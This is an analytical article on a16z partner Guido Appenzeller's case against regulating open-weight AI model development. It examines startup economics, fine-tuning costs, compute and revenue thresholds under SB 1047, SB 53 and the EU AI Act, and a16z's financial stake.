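# Guido Appenzeller's case for openly released AI models

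## Who Appenzeller is and where he has made his case

Guido Appenzeller is a computer scientist and an investing partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm. He holds that developers should be free to publish AI models for anyone to download, and that lawmakers should regulate how people use models, not how developers build them. His opponents reply that a published model can help criminals as well as startups, and that nobody can take it back.

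He came to AI policy from computer networking. He studied physics in Karlsruhe and took his doctorate at Stanford, where he was a consulting assistant professor from 2008 to 2010, according to his official biography, a16z's *Guido Appenzeller*. At Stanford he headed the Clean Slate Lab and led the team that developed version 1.0 of OpenFlow, according to a conference biography, ONUG's *Guido Appenzeller*. OpenFlow is an open standard that lets software on a separate machine control where a network switch sends traffic, whichever company built the switch. The team also wrote reference versions of the switch and controller software that others could build on.

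Appenzeller co-founded Voltage Security, which HP later bought, and Big Switch Networks, which Arista acquired. He then served as chief technology officer for cloud and networking at VMware, product chief at Yubico, and chief technology officer of Intel's Data Platforms Group. The chip industry association SEMI describes his VMware and Intel roles the same way. According to the CV in Stackforce's *Guido Appenzeller*, he joined a16z as a special advisor in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and became a partner in January 2024.

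Policy is a small part of what he publishes. Most of his recent writing for the firm announces investments or covers infrastructure and coding tools. That background supports his account of how small companies build models more than it supports his judgments about what a malicious user could do with one.

### What "open" means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes open-weight models as ones whose weights the public can use, inspect and fine-tune, though the developer has not released the full training code or data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task or subject. Users of a closed model never get the weights. They send requests to the developer's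 service or a licensed host and receive answers.

The practical difference is who controls the model. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, refuse a customer, watch for abuse or switch the model off. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them, run them on a private machine and train them further without asking anyone.

"Open source" is an older and stricter term. In software, it means that the source code is public, under a licence that lets others change and redistribute it. For AI, the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires enough information about the training data for others to build an equivalent model. Hardly any well-known model meets it. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the required information about training data.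 A public consortium in Switzerland did meet the strict definition, releasing its national model's weights, data and training code together.

Appenzeller mostly says "open source" for both, but he usually means open weights. In one of his examples, a startup has the weights of an "open source" model but cannot find out how much training went into it. This loose usage is common in the industry and mostly harmless, but it makes one of his comparisons seem stronger than it is. He likens AI models to Linux, the free operating system that thousands of contributors built over decades. Anyone can read the Linux source code, see what each part does and rebuild the whole, whereas someone with a model's weights can alter the model but cannot reconstruct how it was made.

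### An essay, a conversation and a podcast

The earliest of his main texts is *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), an essay published on the firm's website on 28 May 2025. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, later said that legislators kept telling the firm their bills were not meant for small companies and asking how to leave them out, and that he took the question to Appenzeller. The usual tool is a threshold, so that only companies above it must comply. Appenzeller and Perault reject thresholds based on computing power or training cost and recommend using revenue instead.

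The essay is therefore about which companies a law should cover, a narrower subject than the general case for open models. It treats openness as a fact about the industry that helps competition, because small developers can enter the market, but makes regulation harder, because several companies may each have paid for part of the same model.

His fullest statement is a recorded conversation with Perault, a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, which the firm published with a transcript. a16z's podcast listing dates it to 3 December 2025, after California had passed SB 53, a disclosure law for large AI developers. Perault plays the sceptical legislator for much of it, asking why great computing power should not bring great responsibility and whether safety justifies some burden on startups. Appenzeller therefore answers objections, but they come from a colleague who shares his conclusion and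 seldom follows up. He also goes beyond the essay by describing what he hears in startups' board meetings, explaining why he doubts the main accounts of AI danger, and pointing to the Chinese and European models that anyone can download.

The last text is a podcast episode, The a16z Show's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), posted on 20 January 2026. The episode was already out by 25 November 2025, according to Metacast's listing, *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2025). Appenzeller and his colleague Martin Casado, who leads the firm's infrastructure team, interview Beyang Liu, chief technology officer of the software company Sourcegraph. Most of the 47 minutes are about programming with AI agents, and roughly the last quarter is about policy.

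Appenzeller says little in that part. He objects that some state laws reach anybody who makes a model available in the state, so that in theory any one state could set policy for the whole country. He adds that for a small startup, building an open-weight model has become "extremely hard" because of the legal risk. The more striking lines belong to the other two men. Liu reports that the open models his company found most effective for agent work were all of Chinese origin. Casado guesses that lawsuits and talk of developer liability have left American labs "gun shy", and he presents it as a guess. (The published transcript labels the speakers only by letter, and Appenzeller's lines are his by elimination.)

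Beyond these texts, Appenzeller has little on record. He mentions SB 1047, the Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, only in passing, as "a draft in California" with a compute threshold. Anjney Midha, another a16z investor, argued the firm's case against the bill in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, and he, rather than Appenzeller, brought up academics. The researchers Appenzeller describes are the founders and staff of startups, a handful of people with doctorates around a table.

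Appenzeller argues in these texts that restricting open models would not make AI much safer. He does not go as far as claiming that openness makes AI safer, as his firm, a16z, does in *AI for Startups*, a joint statement that credits open-source models with "real-time peer review". His three texts predate the public fight over open weights in the summer of 2026, when 235 companies signed an open letter defending them (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

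### The argument and the principle behind it

Pieced together from the essay and the December conversation, his case runs like this:

1. Most startups do not train a model from nothing. They take an open base model and train it further, for legal work, say. Open releases therefore let small teams compete.
2. When several parties build a model in stages, nobody can say cleanly how much computing or money went into it, or whose it was. Thresholds that count either one will catch startups, and faster chips soon make any fixed number meaningless.
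3. Compliance work that a large company gives to its lawyers can stall a company of seven people. Worry about liability also makes American companies slower to publish models.
4. Restrictions on American developers do little for safety, since anyone can get capable models from abroad, and since a model's size says little about how dangerous it is.
5. The law should govern the use of AI and leave its development alone. If lawmakers must have a size limit, revenue is the best available.

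Appenzeller's argument depends more on the safety claim than its place in the list suggests. If thresholds do miss their targets and paperwork does burden small firms most, that is a reason to target the rules better or make them lighter, and the essay itself looks for a better threshold. To conclude that lawmakers should not regulate development at all, Appenzeller must also show that rules at that stage would protect hardly anyone.

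He puts the principle most directly in the a16z conversation: "Don't regulate the scientists and researchers". He thinks regulation makes most sense once a product is on the market and has a use. He compares models to ordinary software. No law limits how good a database or web server a programmer may write, or what it can do. Restrictions begin when somebody uses the web server to run a particular website. He sees models as no different from any earlier technology, and says that in many cases the laws already exist. For example, the law is clear on image generators that produce child sexual abuse material, and he says nearly every image-generation site now filters its model's output.

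He also gives a practical reason. He tells Perault that he probably could not write a perfect rule for research and development if asked, and that he sympathises with legislators who find it hard. People broadly agree on how a finished product should behave, but they have much less to guide them when regulating a group of researchers "staring at very large matrix multiplication".

The phrase "regulate harmful use", often used as shorthand for this whole position, did not originate with Appenzeller. It was the firm's policy line by September 2025, when Perault and McCune (2025) contrasted it with regulating model development in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. In the December conversation, Perault brings it up and Appenzeller says it makes sense to him.

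The software comparison works best for hosted services. The image sites in his example run the model themselves, so there is a company to hold responsible and a place to put the filter. A closed lab is in much the same position, because it operates the model it builds and a law on use would reach it as the operator. When a developer publishes weights, it supplies the equivalent of the web server, and other people run the sites, some of them privately and with no filter. A law on use still applies to those people, but somebody has to find them first, which usually happens after the harm.

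Revenue fits the principle of regulating use less well than the essay suggests. Appenzeller and Perault describe a revenue threshold as a rule about how an AI system "is used, not how it was built", but revenue measures how much a company sells. A legislature could use a revenue threshold to decide who must comply and still put every duty on development. Perault partly concedes this. He says the most common criticism of the essay was that he and Appenzeller sought exemptions from bad policy when they should have argued for good policy, and he thought the criticism fair. The threshold is best read as a fallback for places where rules on development are coming anyway.

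### a16z's financial interest

Appenzeller tells Perault that he invests in small startups and sits in their board meetings, and much of his evidence comes from that work. His firm makes money when such companies grow. Some of these companies make open models, while others host them or build products on them. Cheap, freely modifiable models lower the companies' costs.

a16z's growth fund, for example, led a financing round for Sourcegraph, as the firm's *Investing in Sourcegraph* (2021) announced. In the podcast, Liu explains that his coding agent relies heavily on open models as well as closed ones, and that the company trains existing models further rather than starting from scratch. So when Liu tells two a16z partners that America needs better open models, all three have a financial stake in the question. Listeners get only the standard notice that the firm may hold investments in the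 companies discussed.

The sums can be very large. The infrastructure team, which includes Appenzeller, had backed both the AI coding tool Cursor and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many open and closed models. Buyers acquired the two companies within four days of each other in the summer of 2026. *A16z’s Martin Casado* (Dotan, 2026) reports that OpenRouter returned more than fifty times the investment in two years. A commentator in *Open Weight* says the firm wants models to become a cheap commodity because its startups cannot afford the best closed ones.

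a16z has also put money into closed labs, including OpenAI. Cheap open models can push down the prices closed labs charge, so the firm has money on both sides of that competition. Its interests conflict much less on rules for model development, since lighter rules suit both open and closed developers. The firm spends in line with that shared interest. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of its portfolio, reports that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped launch a $100 million political fund.

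None of this makes Appenzeller wrong, and an investor who sits on startup boards hears things that a legislator does not. But he rarely names the companies in his stories, and he met them because his firm had chosen to fund them, so an outsider cannot check how typical they are.

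## How open models help small companies compete with closed labs

Training a capable model from scratch costs more than most startups can raise. Appenzeller's case for openness starts from a division of labour in which a large developer pays for the training and publishes the weights, and many small companies build on them.

### From base model to product

Appenzeller and Perault divide training into three phases. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on extremely large, unlabeled datasets to build general abilities. Pre-training was traditionally the main cost. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, curated set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. People often write these examples by hand. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies to the same request, a person or a second model ranks them, and the developer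 uses the ranking to make good replies more likely.

One company does not have to do all three. A developer such as Meta can pay for pre-training and release the result as a base model. A startup can then download it and carry out the later phases for a single field. In the December conversation, Appenzeller gives the example of a model for lawyers. The startup runs the finished model on machines it owns or rents and sells a product built around the model. It still pays for hardware, but it does not pay a closed lab each time a customer asks a question.

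A startup that builds on an open model may pay only a tiny share of the total cost, because it doesn't pay for the research behind the model. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used its own model to generate about a million worked chains of reasoning, then fine-tuned Meta's open Llama model on them. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, the research behind the reasoning chains cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research on the models involved cost closer to $1 billion.

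Besides cheap products, they want open models to support startups, which they argue are critical to American innovation. Without startups, they say, the market would end up with a few powerful companies and less choice for consumers. They also want small companies to compete in developing models. A startup with a fine-tuned model can take customers from a closed lab's legal or coding product, but even with open weights, competing at the frontier of model building still requires somebody to pay for pre-training. Beyang Liu of Sourcegraph told The a16z Show that it would be "fiscally irresponsible" for his company to pre-train its own model.

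### The comparison with Linux

Appenzeller and Perault compare this to Linux, where so many people and organisations have added and removed code that nobody can say exactly who contributed what. The comparison fairly describes how developers work. For instance, developers of image generators combine an OpenAI model that interprets pictures with a separate model that produces them, and some language models are built from parts of others.

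The comparison with Linux is weaker on how the shared material is made and improved. A startup cannot rebuild its base model the way a programmer can rebuild Linux. The Linux licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes, whereas a company that fine-tunes an open model can usually keep the result to itself.

The biggest difference between Linux and open models is that open models depend on a few suppliers. If one company stops contributing to Linux, the others can carry on from the same code, but startups cannot make the next generation of models if the few firms that can afford pre-training stop releasing weights. They would keep the models they have, which would become outdated. A few releases can also change a lot. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open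 models shrank by roughly half in one week of October 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Before that week, more than twenty Chinese open models were better than the best Western one.

Firms that release weights can also attach conditions. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the strongest open models. Its licence lets others build on it, but companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. A small startup falls below that threshold but may cross it if it succeeds.

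### Rival hosts and falling prices

Open weights can also help startups that don't train models. Any company with the hardware can serve an open model to customers if the licence allows it. Because these hosts sell the same model, they have to compete on price and speed.

In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) estimated how fast the price of using language models was falling. For each month, he found the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In November 2021, only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three years later, the cheapest was a small Llama model on the hosting service Together.ai, at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For models scoring 83, a level GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price dropped about 62-fold in twenty months.

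Competition between hosts of open models was one of six causes Appenzeller listed. The others were better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, more efficient software, smaller models and better tuning. He did not estimate how much each contributed. He also warned that developers might have trained their models on the test.

These figures are dated, and prices now seem to be falling more slowly. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model had fallen about sixtyfold over 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The earlier figures and Mozilla's may define that class differently, so the comparison is rough. Prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first list-price increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Rival hosts limit such increases because customers can use the same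 weights elsewhere, but those hosts also have to pay for chips.

According to Mozilla, the best open model on 1 September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. A startup that spends $100,000 a month on Fable 5 would pay $30,000 for the same number of tokens from the open model. But models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. If the open model needs twice as many, the bill is $60,000, and at about 3.3 times as many, the startup saves nothing.

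According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, AT&T cut its AI spending by 56% and measured a 2% drop in quality, and Pinterest now spends $8 on work that used to cost $100. Both large companies have engineers to spare for the switch, but a startup may not.

### How far behind open models are

Cheap models help a startup only if they are good enough. The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October, it had estimated the gap at around three months, according to its *Open-weight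 models*.

Mozilla estimated a similar lag, 4.4 months, using the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the closed leader can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Forecasts that the gap was about to vanish have failed so far. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date, but he did not believe the result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the new Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.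 The 93-day figure is at the short end of these estimates, but it describes one model soon after its release, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

Open models are also further behind in some areas than the averages suggest. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that, after a correction for this, Kimi K3 performed roughly as the existing trend would have predicted for its size, and that it would usually lose to the top closed models. Experts cited in August by NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* put Chinese models six to twelve months behind.

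I think a single number would oversimplify the evidence, since three months and twelve months can both be right for different work.

### Harvey's model for lawyers

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and whose investors include a16z and OpenAI, is the closest real case to Appenzeller's example. For years it sent customers' work to closed models. Usage jumped after an update to its AI agents in March 2026. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. It was then spending about $1.50 to serve each dollar of revenue.

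In August Harvey introduced Tenet, a model it had built on Kimi K3. Harvey says it prepared about 1,750 mock assignments, each with a short request from a law firm partner, a file of client documents and an expert's marking scheme. Kimi K3 attempted each assignment repeatedly, another model graded the results, and reinforcement learning favoured the attempts that scored well without running long. The training used about 150 high-end Nvidia chips for two months, or some 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $5 an hour, that would cost roughly $1 million, excluding the lawyers who helped write and check the material.

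Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, reports in *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* that Tenet completed 19.7% of the tasks on Harvey's own legal benchmark, against 10.8% for the unmodified Kimi K3. A task counts only if the work meets every criterion in the marking scheme. But the scores depend heavily on the set-up, and changing it raised Kimi K3's score more than Harvey's training did. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark, the unmodified Kimi K3 passed 26.7% of tasks and Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2%, according to Moonshot AI.

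Harvey's margin was positive again by September. Constantin credits Tenet and "other changes to how it uses AI", but nobody has published how much each contributed. I would not give Tenet most of the credit, because Harvey launched it as a research preview and was still looking for the computing power to bring the work into production.

Harvey is not small either. Its annual revenue is running at more than $350 million, and investors value it at over $15 billion. A specialist can also lose its lead quickly. According to Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*, several general-purpose closed models beat Harvey's earlier custom system at particular legal tasks on the company's own benchmark in 2025, and Harvey turned to models from several vendors instead of building its own. A startup that specialises an open model may have to repeat that work with each new generation of models.

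### Which work stays with the closed labs

Liu described how Sourcegraph, a smaller company, divides work among models in its coding agent, Amp. When he spoke to Appenzeller and Casado in 2025, Sourcegraph still preferred closed models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-5, for the main agent, which plans and carries out difficult changes. It increasingly used smaller models for quick edits and narrow jobs, such as searching a codebase. Liu explained that past a certain quality, a better model adds little to a simple job, and speed matters more. Open weights let Sourcegraph train a model for a specific job. One of its models, which suggests the programmer's next edit, has fewer than ten billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Liu thought a main agent probably needed hundreds of billions.

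Open models have improved a great deal since then, but the division persists. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead of closed models at building websites and almost level at command-line work. In expert-graded professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra came top in late November in a test of high-value work such as chip design, finance and law. They add that many tasks already don't justify the price of Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2.

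That leaves open models a large market. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that their share of tokens on Vercel, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Token share is a poor guide to revenue because open models cost less per token, and Gillin finds that companies are adding open models without abandoning the most advanced closed ones. Open models are also harder to run. In Mozilla's survey of developers, they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed models, and Mozilla attributes the gap to deployment tools rather than the models' abilities.

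Apart from price, a startup has another reason to want an open model, because the closed lab that supplies it may also be its competitor. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral and has his own open models to promote, cited Anthropic, which cut off the coding company Windsurf while building a coding product itself. Developers also told Palazzolo, in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, that they built apps on Fable 5 only to see it withdrawn soon after release. Downloaded weights remove the risk of losing access, but only for work an open model can do. Anthropic has reminded investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks.

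## What restrictions would cost startups and academics

Laws on AI development usually apply only to models above a certain size. Appenzeller argues that nobody can measure size unambiguously once a startup builds on another company's model, and that the resulting confusion would burden small firms with paperwork, delay and legal risk.

### Whose training counts

In the December conversation, Appenzeller asks how many training operations went into a startup's model for lawyers. The startup could count its own operations, those of the base model's developer, or both. If the law counts both, a few days of fine-tuning on a very large open model could put a small company over a threshold that legislators set for the biggest labs. The startup may be unable to calculate the total, because the weights don't show how much training produced them and the base model's developer may have started from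 someone else's model.

A threshold based on spending raises the same difficulty. Appenzeller and Perault imagine one developer spending $40 million on pre-training and another spending $10 million on fine-tuning the result. The second model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the rule counts the pre-training. Perault also describes a New York bill with a threshold of $100 million in total training costs, and Appenzeller replies that some of a16z's startups spent more than that in their first year. Perault points out that a running total with no time limit will eventually exceed the threshold for any company that keeps training. Appenzeller adds that as chips get faster, even hobbyists will eventually be able to run any fixed number of operations.

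The cost of developing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the essay's main example, ranges from under $1,000 if only the final training run is counted to close to $1 billion if all the research behind it is included. Appenzeller and Perault don't show how they reached the first figure, but a rough check is possible.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, or 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. The essay mentions about a million reasoning examples but doesn't give their length, so the table below uses assumed lengths. The number of passes through the data and the rental prices are also assumptions. The table further assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed for ordinary training.

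| Tokens per example | Passes through the data | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $2 | 292 | about $580 |
| 5,000 | 1 | $2 | 1,458 | about $2,900 |
| 5,000 | 2 | $3 | 2,917 | about $8,750 |
| 10,000 | 3 | $3 | 8,750 | about $26,000 |

At $2 an hour and with a single pass, the cost stays under $1,000 only if the examples average less than about 1,700 tokens. Appenzeller may have assumed a faster chip. He credits the H100 with four quadrillion operations a second, a peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, and at that speed the second row would cost about $290. A few thousand dollars seems more realistic. The correction barely weakens his argument, since even $26,000 is tiny beside $1 billion, and the choice of what to count matters far more than how precisely it is counted.

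### How California and the EU count it

The $1 billion figure includes years of research, and Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) did not count that research. The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

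The bill also set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer with duties of its own only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer's training did not count toward this threshold. The most expensive entry in the table comes to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/2,400 of the threshold. Harvey's two months of training on Kimi K3 would come to about 3 × 10^23 operations at the same assumed chip speed, a hundredth of the threshold.

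The bill's drafting left a gap. It defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as a model whose fine-tuning stayed below the operations limit but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a cheaper fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative of the old one. A small company would have to pay a lawyer to interpret this, even though the bill plainly aimed at much larger projects.

California's later law, SB 53, is less clear about inherited computing. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total, which is the result Appenzeller fears. However, the duties apply to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who "has used, or intends to use"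 that much computing power to train the model. On the most natural reading, a startup could own a frontier model without being a frontier developer. But the definition of a developer refers back to the cumulative count, so this reading is open to dispute.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. The company's duties then cover only the changes it made and the new data it used.

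The guidelines also cover the startup Appenzeller describes, which cannot find out how much computation went into training its base model. If the startup cannot estimate the amount either, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a third of 10^25) for a base model in the EU's highest-risk class, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. DeepSeek's fine-tune would stay below the lower figure in every row of the table. Harvey's training, on the rough estimate above, would reach about a tenth of the higher figure.

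Appenzeller also worries that big companies will get around thresholds by having another firm train a model abroad and release it openly, then using it themselves. The EU rule partly covers this as well, since a company that has a model developed for it and markets that model under its own name is the provider.

The one-third test gives less certainty than its arithmetic suggests. The guidelines do not bind courts, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that whether a change is significant is still judged case by case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that a company selling a modified model under its own name or trademark could become responsible for it even below the threshold, and startups usually sell under their own names. The rules are also still changing, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reported new guidance on general-purpose models in July 2026.

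Appenzeller is therefore right that a single total is a bad test for a model with several makers, but wrong to treat the problem as unsolvable, because a law could be written to count only what each company adds. This approach leaves more of the responsibility with whoever published the base model, so it may shift legal risk from a startup to the company whose weights the startup needs.

### Seven people and an impact report

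Appenzeller's best evidence on compliance is his seven-person company, which has nobody with a background in law or politics and spends much of its investors' money on computing. If a law requires an impact report or an outside audit, the founders must hire somebody or pay another firm to do the work while their competitors keep building.

Appenzeller doesn't estimate what compliance would cost, but one compliance officer would be an eighth of the staff at his seven-person company and a negligible share at Google. Delay may hurt more than the salary, because he sees these companies as running a "foot race" in which the fastest wins.

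Few seven-person companies, however, would have faced SB 1047's full requirements. The bill required a written safety protocol, an annual outside audit and a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, but only from companies that crossed the thresholds above. Some of Appenzeller's startups raise more than $100 million. A company that spends $100 million on computing for one model could set aside 1% of that, $1 million, for lawyers and auditors, but it would still lose time.

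SB 53 is lighter, partly because legislators listened to this complaint. An amendment added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a second Assembly analysis. A frontier developer below the threshold must publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

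Even $500 million in annual revenue does not reliably separate small companies from large ones. Appenzeller mentions a company that reached that rate after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. Perault concedes that many legislators would think such a company could afford a lawyer, and it is hard to disagree.

Appenzeller says some founders have told him they are putting off expansion in Europe because the rules are too complicated, and that some open models now come with licences allowing use anywhere except the EU. He names neither the founders nor the models. The European Commission's guidelines give developers a reason to write such licences. If a developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europe becomes the provider in the developer's place. A European startup must then either go without the model or break the licence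 and take on the provider's paperwork.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of openly licensed models outside the highest-risk class don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or appoint an EU representative, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The licence has to be genuinely free, so Kimi K3's would probably not qualify, because larger hosts need a separate agreement. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far enforced the rules mainly through technical discussions with companies, although it gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

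### University researchers

The researchers and PhD students Appenzeller describes work at startups, and he makes no separate argument about universities. Others made one during the fight over SB 1047.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and critic of the bill, called open-source development "important in the private sector, but vital to academia". Appenzeller's colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault quote her in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) and explain that researchers need open tools to reproduce results and build on earlier work. A university group can rarely afford to pre-train a large model, and a closed model's developer can change or withdraw it during a study.

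Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that parts of it would directly harm research, academic and small-business users of open models. (EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models.) They objected to making developers certify what other people would do with a model, and compared this to holding a word processor's maker responsible for a ransom note written with it. They also expected startups and universities to exceed the computing threshold soon.

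The last prediction leaves out the bill's cost test. At the chip speed and $2 price used above, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same training would cost a university about $14 million, and the bill would not cover the model because that is below its $100 million threshold. The later text also replaced the standard they criticised, "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, with a weaker duty to take reasonable care.

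The revenue threshold that Appenzeller prefers could be worse for universities. A large research university can take in more than $500 million a year, and SB 53's definitions don't exempt universities. This is hypothetical for now, since a university would first have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

In *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* (Interconnects, July 2024), Nathan Lambert argued that SB 1047 was more likely to hurt academics indirectly, by making companies less willing to publish the models that academics study. He thought complaints about small firms' compliance costs were common to technology regulation in general. He considered it more serious that a developer might be held responsible for harm from later versions of its model, which would make it warier of releasing weights.

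Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, rejected the claim that the bill would effectively ban open releases. Its shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, so developers did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Wiener added that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever its size, under ordinary injury law. The bill let only the attorney general sue, and only in narrow circumstances.

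The bill contained no ban, as Wiener said, but it did forbid a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause catastrophic harm. A closed lab can watch its users and change its safeguards after launch, whereas a company that publishes weights has to judge the risk once, including the risk from versions it will never see. The bill therefore made open release legally riskier than closed release, as Lambert feared. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so we don't know how much difference this would have made.

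### Did fear of liability hand the lead to China?

Appenzeller believes the damage happened anyway. He tells Perault that American open-source innovation has slowed "in part" because companies worry about being sued over a release, and that in some areas the best open models now come from China.

The Chinese lead in use is well documented. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. They also cite a study by a16z and OpenRouter that put Chinese open models at up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, though that figure reflects OpenRouter's customers more than AI users worldwide. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

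These numbers show who is ahead but not why. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that early hostility from policymakers "likely cast a shadow" over open development, since a developer facing extra legal risk for open models would naturally choose closed ones. They cite SB 1047 and proposals for government licensing of models. Their account of the incentive is reasonable, but they name no company that cancelled a release because of it.

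Martin Casado was less sure on The a16z Show, where he called regulation the "easy answer" and said "I just don't know how true that is" before offering his guess about "gun shy" labs. Liu thought policy and funding had both played a part, but admitted having no inside knowledge of the labs.

The timing doesn't fit the liability theory well. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, while the legislature was still considering SB 1047. By Ramaswamy and Perault's own account, the political climate then improved. A federal review recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan encouraged open releases. Yet in the podcast, recorded later that year, Casado was still asking where Meta's new open models were. If fear of new laws had been the main obstacle, American releases should have recovered sooner.

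The legal climate did not stop OpenAI, which would be an obvious target for lawsuits, from publishing open-weight models in August 2025. Casado suspected that concern about copyright had made OpenAI very careful with the training data. That legal fear comes from copyright law, which a16z's proposals on development rules would leave in place. Liu complained that American open models did not use software tools reliably enough for his coding agent.

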